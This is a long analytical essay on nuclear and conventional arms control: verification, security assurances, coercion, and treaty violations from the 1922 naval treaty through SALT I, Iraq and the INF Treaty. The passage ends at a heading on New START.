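The arms races in the settings Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure measures the size of the rivalries, including spending that no treaty would have prevented, and not the share of arms control failures that the trade-off explains. Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off caused a substantial portion of all failures, which is plausible but goes beyond what their cases show.

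The interwar talks are a useful comparison because the same governments limited one kind of weapon and failed to limit others over the same years. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington on capital ships, the largest warships. The treaty, held in the archive of Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), required them to abandon their building programmes and build only replacements. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, and France and Italy 175,000 each. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018), Japan's share was 315,000 tons, and no replacement battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

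The treaty did not provide for inspectors, and the governments saw no need for them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty thought no one could seriously doubt how many ships a country had or how big their guns were. A navy might slightly exceed the tonnage limit unnoticed, but the Admiralty was confident it would spot a large excess.

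Armies and air forces were different because they could draw on civilians and civilian factories. A country with conscription could call up trained men within weeks, and British officials observed that any German of military age was a potential soldier. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. No spy could tell whether such a factory was part of a secret military plan, since it might become part of one only when war came.

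Inspectors could have helped, as they had after the First World War, when the Allies supervised German disarmament closely. Even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that this had worked. France wanted inspections in any new agreement on land or air forces. Britain refused, largely because inspectors would have seen that its own stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a problem the First Lord of the Admiralty described as the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials also worried that Japanese inspectors might learn how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

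The British case fits the model only loosely. In the model, the armer fears that the monitor will use what it learns to attack or outbuild it. Britain did not expect a French attack. It had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that inspections would show France, as well as potential enemies, how little the promise was worth.

Coe and Vaynman searched conference transcripts and internal British and American papers and found little support for the rival explanation that governments limited battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons. Delegates argued about which weapons were offensive, but each country tended to describe as defensive the weapons it relied on most.

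The naval limits also complicate the case for equal terms, because Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage and France and Italy accepted a third. The limits held down spending on large warships for more than a decade. They collapsed in the 1930s after politics changed in Germany and Japan, even though battleships were still easy to count.

### Missile silos seen from space

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused the inspectors. American officials were privately uneasy about them too. Coe and Vaynman cite a government paper from that year, which warned that checking re-entry vehicles, which carry a missile's warheads to their targets, might reveal how American warheads worked.

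Eight years later the two countries agreed to something similar without inspectors. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, researchers had worked intensively on ways to verify an agreement without access to the other side's territory. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met in Moscow and signed SALT I, which consisted of a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles.

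The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that satellites were used to verify compliance with the agreement. In the agreement's text, *1972 SALT I* (1972), each side promises to use its national technical means of verification lawfully, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to deliberately hide things from them.

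The agreement relied on satellites, which could photograph a silo or a submarine but could not count the missiles in a warehouse, so the negotiators limited launchers. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to add many more warheads. Governments can avoid the trade-off by limiting only what they can see, but the arms race may then continue in whatever remains hidden.

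Satellites could show that a silo existed, but it was harder to show what it was for. The SALT I Interim Agreement banned new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists new Soviet silos among the alleged violations, but the Soviet Union said they were launch control centres.

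American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so Coe and Vaynman can't be quite right that the 1964 proposal failed and SALT I succeeded because the United States launched spy satellites in between. But the satellites' coverage did get much better over that period, and officials came to trust it enough to drop the demand for inspectors.

But the military balance had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind in missiles, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. By 1972 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Better satellites let the United States do without inspectors, but they don't explain why the Soviet Union had become willing to stop building launchers.

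### Iraq, 1991–2003

Iraq is the hardest case to interpret. After an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which prohibited Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, would check the chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the IAEA would check the nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association, the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of sanctions to its disarmament.

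In the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, Daryl Kimball credits the inspectors with ridding Iraq of most of its prohibited capabilities, even without its full cooperation. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing the inspectors and stopped cooperating with them in 1998. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to end programmes that no longer existed.

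Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of exposure. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence, which had underestimated Iraq's nuclear progress before the war, so it needed very intrusive inspections. But it was also helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him, and inspections could help them too. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could learn how his guards protected him.

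Saddam Hussein's fear that weapons inspections would threaten his regime had some basis. UNSCOM, the UN inspection body in Iraq, was supposed to be neutral and able to report on compliance without leaking secrets, but the CIA got its people into inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved palaces, the security office or similar sites. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had weapons.

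The political scientist Reid Pauly reads the Iraqi records differently in *Sanctions with Inspectors*. He thinks the main obstacle for most of the 1990s was Saddam's growing belief that sanctions would stay whatever Iraq did. Iraq secretly destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, along with many of the records that could have proved it. Its leaders expected a short inspection and decided to admit only what the inspectors already knew, because they feared each admission would give Washington another reason to punish them. By August 1991 Saddam was already complaining that he had given up everything and got nothing back.

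Iraq tried again in November 1993, when it accepted long-term monitoring in the hope that the Security Council would lift sanctions immediately. The Council kept them in place, and the next year Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to pressure it into lifting them, then backed down.

In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Saddam's staff listed what Kamil knew, and Iraq disclosed all of it. The staff also packed boxes of hidden documents into a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. A later CIA review concluded that Iraq was genuinely trying to come clean while saving face. At the time, Western governments concluded from the documents that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

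The disclosures of 1995 favour Pauly's explanation that Iraq hid its old weapons programmes to avoid further punishment. Iraq became much more open about them after Kamil defected, when Washington was about to learn of them and there was no point in hiding them. His defection should not have had that effect if Iraq had concealed the programmes out of fear for Saddam's safety.

The evidence that Iraq feared exposure is stronger from 1996, when UNSCOM began investigating Iraq's methods of concealment, which took inspectors to military sites and palaces. Pauly accepts that Washington was asking for too much later in the decade, especially after 1998, when American law made Saddam's removal official policy. That date seems late, since the inspectors left in December 1998, after the disputes over access to palaces.

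Neither reading explains why Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002. Pauly says his theory fails this test. The case also fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's reading, because the United States was preparing to invade and had more use than ever for what inspectors might see.

Coe and Vaynman think that Saddam would have accepted any inspections, however thorough, if they had posed no danger to him, and that there would then have been no war. Their own model gives reason to doubt this, because in it the armer complies in return for a reward from the monitor. The obvious reward for Iraq was an end to sanctions, but in March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. By March 2003, according to Pauly, President Bush was saying privately that American forces would invade even if Saddam left the country.

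Neutral inspectors who could be trusted not to help coup plotters might have got into more of Iraq's palaces in 1996, but they could not have promised that sanctions would end. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with or without inspectors, and in 1998 he chose sanctions without inspectors.

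## The case for security assurances

Saddam's preference for sanctions without inspectors made sense if he expected sanctions either way. A threat gives a government reason to comply only if complying would spare it the punishment. Thomas Schelling made this point with the example of a gunman who says "One more step and I shoot", which gives no reason to stop to someone who expects to be shot anyway.

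Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that governments and scholars focus on the threat and forget the assurance that must accompany it. His closing chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes a ransomware attack in May 2017, when hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for their return. A week later only about 300 victims had paid. Some victims presumably had backups, but one in Shanghai said that paying might not unlock the files, and the hackers made little effort to unlock them.

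### When a credible threat fails

A simple condition describes the choice that a threatened state faces. Let p be the chance of punishment if it defies the threat, q the chance of punishment if it complies, and P the harm that punishment would do. If the state defies, it keeps its weapons and can expect harm of p × P. If it complies, it loses the weapons and can still expect harm of q × P. It therefore complies if

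(p − q) × P > the value of the weapons

The numbers below are invented, as an illustration. Punishment does harm of 10, and the weapons are worth 4.

| Chance of punishment if it defies (p) | Chance if it complies (q) | (p − q) × P | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 7 | Complies |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 3.5 | Refuses |

The threat in the second row is more credible, but it fails. A harsher punishment could make it work, since raising the harm from 10 to 12 brings the total to 4.2. But if the state expects punishment equally whether or not it concedes, p − q is zero and increasing the harm will not persuade it to concede. Pauly similarly says that targets will run bigger risks to avoid worse punishment, but do not concede if they are sure the punishment is coming anyway.

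### The assurance dilemma

Pauly uses the term "coercive assurance" for a threatening state's promise not to punish a target that complies. His main claim, the assurance dilemma, is that steps that make a threat more credible make this promise less credible. In terms of the condition, a state that tries to raise p also tends to raise q.

Moving an army to the border shows that a threat is serious, but the target cannot easily tell whether the troops are there to back up a demand or to invade. Negotiations do not settle the question. Japan kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war.

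A state can also mean its promise and still end up punishing a target that complied. Pauly gives several reasons:

- It may have tied several demands to one punishment. If the same sanctions punish a weapons programme and human rights abuses, giving up the weapons brings no relief. Pauly thinks this is partly why South Africa refused the NPT in the 1980s.
- It may lose control of its partners or its own legislature. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British fort in North America and let the garrison leave. His Native allies, who had come for plunder and felt cheated by the terms, attacked the retreating columns.
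- It may change its mind because of what the target admits. A government that confesses to a secret laboratory may convince its enemies that there are others.

He proposes a remedy for each. The threatening state can attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that the target gets some relief for meeting only some of them. It can buy off the partners who might wreck a deal, or keep them out of the talks. And it can tell the target privately what it already knows, as a detective does with a suspect, so that the target reveals nothing new by confessing.

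*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* recommends that sanctions expire on set dates and that the president have the power to waive them. Letting sanctions lapse is politically easier than voting to reward an enemy. But expiry dates raise the same dilemma, because a target that knows when the sanctions will end may decide to wait.

A target can most safely give in to a threat that the other side has no reason to carry out once the target complies. Pauly takes this idea from Kenneth Oye's work on trade talks, in which one side says, in effect, "If you do X, I'll have no need to do Y". Some threats in an arms race are close to this. A state that threatens to match its rival's new missiles has less reason to build its own if the rival stops, and it saves money by keeping its word. A state that threatens to overthrow a government has no such reason to hold back, because the government is easier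 to overthrow once it has disarmed.

### Pauly's evidence

Threats often fail. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, cites estimates that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. It also reports that American national security strategies since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances. These figures are consistent with his theory, but also with the view that the threats were too weak or the demands too large.

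The record is better in nuclear cases. Pauly counts 21 attempts, against 14 states, to make a state stop pursuing nuclear weapons by threatening sanctions or military action. Fifteen, or 71%, won some concession. He counts generously, including concessions that proved temporary and ones as small as a cancelled purchase. He says the success rate is not evidence for or against the assurance dilemma.

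Pauly draws his evidence from detailed histories of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He compares moments when each government defied its opponents with moments when it gave way, using documents and interviews to judge how much its leaders believed the threats and assurances at the time. He finds that concessions most closely followed a growing belief in the assurances. The exceptions include Iran, which scaled back its weapons work in 2003 with no attempt to assure it, and South Africa, which scrapped its bombs largely because apartheid was ending. Pauly both built the theory and judged what the leaders believed, so another historian might read some of these moments differently.

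Pauly also looks briefly at the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, promised not to invade the island, and secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Two historians later concluded from Russian archives that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been preparing to accept even without the offer on Turkey. If they are right, the threat and the promise not to invade were enough, although Pauly admits that this is a minority view.

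The other crisis is the 1941 American oil embargo on Japan, which had bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. Japan offered significant concessions in August and September, but Roosevelt added two conditions, then ten more demands in November. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would stay whatever they did, and chose war. This may be a failure of assurance, but the ten demands may also have been more than Japan would ever accept. Pauly treats excessive demands as a separate reason for threats to fail, and the two are hard to distinguish here.

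### Power and a record of restraint

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a stronger state can more easily make new demands after the other side complies. They argue that a powerful state can make up for this with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its deals and making no new demands of those who complied. The reputation helps because the state would lose it by cheating, and because past restraint is some evidence of limited aims.

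They tested this in March 2018 with a nationally representative online survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents advised their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatens to harass American forces in the region if the United States refuses. The researchers randomly varied which of the two countries had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or gone back to press Vietnam for more.

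The table shows how much each fact moved the average answer. The first two questions used a five-point scale and the last a four-point scale.

| Question | China is stronger | China has shown restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Would China carry out its threat if refused? | +0.40 | No effect |
| Would China hold back if the United States conceded? | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Should the United States resist? | −0.18 | −0.29 |

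A record of restraint made China's promise more believable without weakening its threat. Cebul and colleagues estimate that such a record made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Greater power made the promise less believable, as the researchers predicted. But it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise, so respondents were more willing to give in to a stronger China.

The result on power counts against the view that the United States fails to coerce weak states because it is strong. Cebul and colleagues reply that their respondents only moderately believed China's threat at the start, so power could still increase that belief. If a target already believes the threat, extra power may add little to p and a good deal to q. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

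The respondents were also ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, judging a claim to some small islands. The researchers expect leaders to react in the same direction, though not necessarily to the same degree. A government deciding whether to give up its main weapon might demand much more reassurance than a single kept agreement. The survey also asked about later pressure, whereas Pauly is mainly concerned with punishment immediately after the target complies.

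### The kinds of assurance on offer

A coercive assurance covers only the punishment that the threatening state controls. A state that gives up weapons may also fear its neighbours, or a rival that has made no threat. Security assurances address these wider fears. A negative assurance is a promise not to attack a state that accepts limits, and a positive one is a promise to help it if somebody else attacks.

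Either promise can be a political statement or a binding treaty, and one state can give it alone or others can guarantee it. Governments can also arrange the exchange so that it relies less on promises. The table lists which fear each arrangement addresses and what discourages states from breaking it.

| Arrangement | Fear it answers | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative assurance | Attack by the state making the promise | Other states become less willing to make deals with it |
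| Positive assurance | Attack by somebody else | Its other allies doubt its word |
| Political declaration | The promise is only private talk | Public embarrassment |
| Legally binding treaty | A new leader will disown the promise | The leader must withdraw openly or break the law |
| Unilateral promise | Hostility from one particular state | That state's reputation only |
| Third-party guarantee | Nobody will respond to a breach | The guarantor may retaliate |
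| Phased exchange | Giving up everything and getting nothing | The cheat loses the steps still to come |
| Retained ability to rebuild | Helplessness if every promise fails | The other state can rearm |

A state can make a positive assurance harder to break by stationing troops in the country it promises to defend. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, gives the example of American troops in West Germany and South Korea during the Cold War. An invader would have had to fight them, which would have put great pressure on the United States to respond. Negative assurances have no equivalent, because a state cannot easily station anything abroad that would prevent its own attack.

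A guarantor helps only if it can resist pressure from the state it is supposed to restrain. In 2023 Qatar was holding $6 billion of Iranian money under a prisoner exchange, and Washington pressed it to freeze the funds again before Iran had used any.

The idea of phased exchange goes back at least to the early 1960s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side announce a small concession, make it, and invite the other to respond in kind. If the other side took advantage, the first would retaliate and then try again. Osgood designed the method to gradually reduce mistrust, but it also limits losses, for the same reason Jervis gave for splitting one large exchange into many small ones. Phased exchange is weakest at the last step, because neither side has anything left to withhold afterward.

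### What the earlier research found

*Security assurances and nuclear nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012) collects studies of how such promises affected countries including Libya, Iran and Japan. *Security Assurances and Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2009) summarises the findings of a 2009 workshop that several of the contributors attended. Assurances seemed very effective in some countries and made little difference in others. They were unlikely to be decisive alone, and in several cases their effect depended a good deal on whether they came with political recognition or economic help. States with serious security fears were the most likely to ask for assurances and the hardest to convince.

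Defence pacts were the most effective security assurances. Bruno Tertrais surveyed nearly every country that had considered a nuclear weapons programme and concluded that an American-style nuclear umbrella had dissuaded some of them, while vague promises, promises from groups of states and negative assurances had achieved little. The statistical evidence for defence pacts is weaker. Knopf's 2010 paper reviews three studies, all of which found that states with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to seek the bomb, but only in some versions of the analysis. Britain and France built bombs despite having such an ally, and Argentina and Brazil did not build them even though they lacked one.

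This is discouraging for rivals, because an adversary needs a negative promise from its enemy. Knopf cautions that the workshop's choice of cases may explain why pacts looked more important. But Wyn Bowen, who studied Libya for the workshop, judged that one negative promise, an American commitment not to seek regime change, was essential to Libya's decision to disarm.

The two kinds of promise can also undermine each other. To protect an ally with nuclear weapons, a state must look ready to use them, which makes its promises of restraint less convincing to the ally's enemy. American commitments to South Korea, for example, make American promises of restraint less convincing to North Korea. Knopf suggests that protecting allies with conventional forces or missile defences might reduce this conflict, but he also thinks that missile defences covering the American homeland would make negative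 assurances less credible, since a country that can block retaliation has less to fear from striking first.

### Promises and later governments

Leaders cannot bind their successors. Hoffman argues in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* that states should stop using security assurances in non-proliferation because the 1994 promises to Ukraine collapsed.

Pauly separates a target's fear that it will be punished even if it complies now from its fear that a later government will bring the punishment back. The first fear matters more, because a state that expects no relief has no reason to negotiate. A state that does expect relief may accept some risk that it will not last, which Pauly calls a concession gamble. Iran took this gamble in 2015, four years after Western air power helped topple the Libyan leader who had disarmed.

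In the earlier example, where defiance carries a 0.8 chance of punishment, the state complies as long as the chance of punishment after compliance is below 0.4. A promise not to punish compliance would therefore be enough even with a 0.3 chance that a successor would break it.

Punishment often does more harm after disarmament, because a state without its weapons is easier to invade. The calculation above assumes the harm is the same before and after. If the harm doubles to 20 for a state that has complied, the chance of punishment after compliance must stay below 0.2, and the same promise is no longer enough. The objection about later governments is therefore strongest where disarmament is complete and hard to reverse. It is weaker between states of similar strength, because each can punish the other for breaking the deal.

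Accepting limits is less risky for a state that keeps some ability to rebuild. Suppose that keeping its engineers and some equipment preserves a quarter of the weapons' value and cuts the later harm from 20 to 15. The state can then accept up to a one-in-three chance of punishment. Pauly counts this kind of retreat as a real concession because the state has decided not to build the weapon now. But the same engineers and equipment would help the state break out of the agreement, so its rival would have less time to respond and would need to monitor it more closely.

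## The case for pressure, and the case that no approach works

A government that expects to win an arms race has little reason to accept a limit, however safe. Advocates of pressure conclude that a rival will negotiate seriously once it expects to lose. A harsher view is that some governments will refuse limits, or sign and then cheat, because they want to overturn the international order and need the weapons to do it. Many hawks hold both views, although the first implies that a state should build weapons to trade away and the second that it should keep the weapons it builds.

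The pressure view fits *The Purposes of Arms Control*, in which John Maurer describes how states use treaties to gain an advantage. He gives several reasons why the other side might sign. One side may trick the other, or a leader in trouble at home may want a treaty badly enough to accept poor terms. The two sides may also gain in different places. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States, but the Americans promised not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific. Or both sides may expect the treaty to favour them in the long run, with one of them mistaken.

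Advocates of pressure can add that a state should compare a treaty with the race it would otherwise face, not with the balance of power on the day it signs. A state that expects to lose that race may be better off accepting poor terms.

### What Washington had to trade in 1972

Maurer's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the half of SALT I that dealt with missile defences. In March 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, proposed Safeguard, a system of a dozen sites across the United States that would give cities and missile silos a limited defence. The Soviet Union had a smaller system around Moscow. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American strengths in precision manufacturing, electronics and computing would eventually let the United States build far better defences than the Soviets could.

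Missile defences can look threatening to an adversary because they would help their owner most if it attacked first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Soviet Union had 1,000 missiles and an American first strike could destroy 900 of them. Without defences, the remaining 100 could still ruin the United States, so Washington would not dare to strike. A hundred reliable interceptors would be nearly useless against all 1,000 missiles, but they might stop the 100 that survived a first strike.

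Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, reasoned in much the same way. In a May 1969 memo, he told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would make the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike (Burr, 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*). Soviet officials who worried about Safeguard for this reason had good grounds for concern.

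Most of the evidence that the Soviets worried about Safeguard comes from American files. Kissinger reported in January 1970 that the Soviet delegation was concerned about Safeguard and that its leader, Vladimir Semenov, thought missile defences were destabilising. In *Harold Brown on SALT*, Smith (1971) reports that Brown, a member of the American delegation, believed limiting Safeguard was Moscow's main tactical interest in the talks. There is less evidence from the Soviet side. *Memorandum from Andropov to Ustinov* (Andropov, 1971) shows that Andropov, the head of the KGB, expected Washington to try to keep Safeguard while restricting Soviet missile defences to Moscow. He did not say whether he thought Safeguard would work.

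Soviet negotiators behaved as if they wanted to stop Safeguard, the American missile defence system. In December 1970 they formally proposed a treaty on missile defences alone, with limits on offensive missiles to come later. Nixon and Kissinger refused, according to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, because the Soviet Union was adding intercontinental missiles quickly while the United States had stopped adding them, and Safeguard was the main thing Washington could offer in return for a halt. In January 1971 Kissinger privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would accept a treaty on defences if Moscow also froze new intercontinental missiles. Within about a month the Soviet leadership agreed in principle, although it still preferred a treaty on defences alone.

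The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It prohibited nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two missile-defence sites, which a later protocol cut to one.

The United States led in missile defence, while the Soviet Union was catching up in offensive missiles. A Department of Defense history says the Soviet buildup had turned American superiority into parity by the time of the signing. Each government gave up some of its lead in return for limits on the weapons in which it was losing ground. American briefing notes from that month, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), promote the deal as having interrupted Soviet programmes without affecting the American one to put several warheads on each missile.

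### A threat that Congress would not pay for

Congress did not want Safeguard, which weakens this account. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. A State Department paper warned that if the Russians saw little chance of Safeguard going ahead, their incentive to negotiate might shrink "almost to the vanishing point". Moscow knew about the opposition; Andropov wrote that Nixon had obtained the money only with great difficulty.

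The Soviets kept negotiating anyway. They may have thought that removing even a modest chance of a national American shield was worth making concessions. But they may also have lost faith in missile defence for their own reasons. Burr cites a CIA analysis from August 1970 that found they had scaled back their plans for Moscow, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm the system. If so, they gave up something they no longer wanted much, and American pressure explains less of the outcome.

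Washington was under pressure too. By late 1969 Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not fund all twelve sites, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviets to whatever Congress would allow. One of the options the Americans offered in April 1970 would have let each side defend only its capital, and the Soviet delegation liked it. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger had expected a refusal, which would have helped them get more money from Congress. Laird worried that news of the Soviet response would leak and hurt Safeguard's chances.

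A year later the Pentagon thought Congress might pay after all and asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Its negotiators fell back to two for one, and Nixon finally accepted equal numbers because he thought Moscow would never agree to less. The missile-defence programme helped to get a treaty, but not one that favoured the United States. By May 1972, according to the briefing notes, full Safeguard could not have passed Congress under any circumstances. The United States had traded away a system it was never going to build, which was good bargaining but is hard to repeat against a rival that can learn from press reports that Congress won't fund the system.

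Laird and Packard also treated the limit as temporary. They and their allies kept the right to do laboratory research and test some components, and they insisted on a withdrawal clause. Maurer says they wanted to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics had improved. He describes President George W. Bush's December 2001 announcement that the United States would leave the treaty as the natural end of their plan. A rival that gives way to pressure therefore risks that the stronger side may drop the limit when it no longer needs it. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, notes that Russia was complying with the treaty when the United States withdrew, and says many countries now question whether Washington can be trusted in negotiations.

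Perkovich also has a more practical objection. A government that threatens to build weapons unless its rival negotiates may end up with a larger arsenal than it needs if the talks fail. If they succeed, the military and its allies in Congress often protect some of the new weapons from being traded, and senators want money for others before they will ratify. *Diverting the Arms Race* argues that SALT I itself spurred the arms race, which continued in the weapons the agreement did not limit. Advocates of pressure can point to a later and larger success, the 1987 treaty that followed NATO's missile deployments in Europe. But the ABM Treaty supports a narrower claim than they usually make, that a weapon can help secure limits if the rival fears it and its owner is willing to give it up.

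### States that do not want stability

David Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that such bargains are no longer worth seeking. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the existing order, while Russia and China are building up their militaries to replace it with one that America does not dominate. A treaty that really limited those buildups would defeat that purpose, so he concludes that neither government will agree to one.

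On this view, the usual case for arms control treats a symptom as a cause. Trachtenberg quotes Ronald Reagan's remark that "we're armed because we mistrust each other", not the reverse. He also cites the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France, but it has no use for them. Limits on Russia and China would be useful, but conflicting aims make agreement difficult. Trachtenberg would still talk to both governments, but he objects to treating the talks as negotiations, because hopes of a treaty would give Washington another excuse to delay modernising its nuclear forces.

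Trachtenberg also cites the ABM Treaty in support of his view. He says Moscow signed it to hold back American technology in an area where the Soviet Union lagged, and that the largest Soviet buildup of missiles suited to attacking American silos came afterwards. Advocates of pressure would agree with him about Moscow's motive but disagree about whether the United States got a good deal. The later buildup is weak evidence of Soviet bad faith, however, because SALT I did not limit warheads and both countries added thousands.

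Trachtenberg's thesis is also hard to test. He writes that agreements with adversaries are "either impossible to conclude or unlikely to benefit U.S. national security interests". A Russian refusal to sign would fit this claim, but so could a signed agreement, because one can always argue that it is unlikely to benefit U.S. security.

A state with hostile aims may still accept limits. Even an ambitious government has to pay for its weapons, and even the greedy state in the Prisoner's Dilemma prefers mutual restraint to a race. It will accept a limit if it expects that cheating would be caught and would leave it worse off. Trachtenberg therefore has to assume more than hostility, namely that Russia and China would rather race without limits than accept any limit that also suited the United States. China's refusal to join three-way talks is consistent with this assumption, but also with Beijing's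 own explanation that its arsenal is too small.

### Three violations

Trachtenberg's better evidence is that Moscow has broken treaties it signed. He refers to decades of cheating and names two cases, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. Perkovich, who favours arms control, agrees that Russia has tended to cheat, and adds Soviet and Russian breaches of the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The three best-known violations differ considerably in how other governments found them and what those governments could do next.

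The worst case was the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing or stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped negotiate the convention, then expanded its programme under cover of a civilian agency, Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and nobody could prove otherwise.

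Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits lapsed within a few years without reaching Russia's military laboratories. Negotiators spent the rest of the decade drafting an inspection system for the convention, and in 2001 the United States rejected their draft.

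The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar ended better. The ABM Treaty let each side build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help to guide a national missile defence. Each side checked the other's compliance by national technical means, such as satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction in central Siberia that looked out across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration called it a violation, and American officials later said they would not sign a new treaty on strategic arms until the Soviets dealt with it. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviet Union dismantled it before it ever operated.

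The third case is the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile. The INF Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, before Russia tested the missile, so other governments had only their own intelligence to detect a violation. American officials later explained that Russia had disguised the tests by firing the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over shorter distances from a mobile one. Analysts had to combine evidence from both kinds of test to see that Russia had a banned weapon.

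The United States made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it, later said the missile's range fell just short of 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Romania. Western governments protested and the United States restricted exports to firms involved, but Russia deployed the missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. It could then build similar missiles, but Russia kept the ones it had.

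These cases show that Moscow was willing to cheat, and on the biological programme it cheated on an enormous scale. They are less damaging to the case for verification, because American intelligence detected the radar years before it could have mattered and the missile before Russia had deployed it. The biological programme, which stayed hidden longest, violated a treaty that had no system of checks. This defence has an obvious weakness, since nobody can count the violations that were never found.

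Washington knew about the 9M729 missile for years but had no response that made Russia regret it, which is the kind of failure after detection that Fred Iklé had feared. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, Washington had leverage because Moscow wanted a new arms treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev's leadership was trying to improve relations. The Soviet Union backed down in 1989, which complicates Trachtenberg's argument because a state's aims can change faster than its weapons.

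Perkovich suggests that cheating can also be a warning that a treaty no longer suits one of its members. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that several other countries were acquiring missiles that the INF Treaty denied only to Russia and the United States. The grievance was real, but Russia could have openly used the treaty's withdrawal clause. Perkovich observes that the United States has tended to withdraw from agreements, whereas Russia has tended to cheat. Withdrawal at least gives the other state some warning, and so more time to respond.

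### How New START ended

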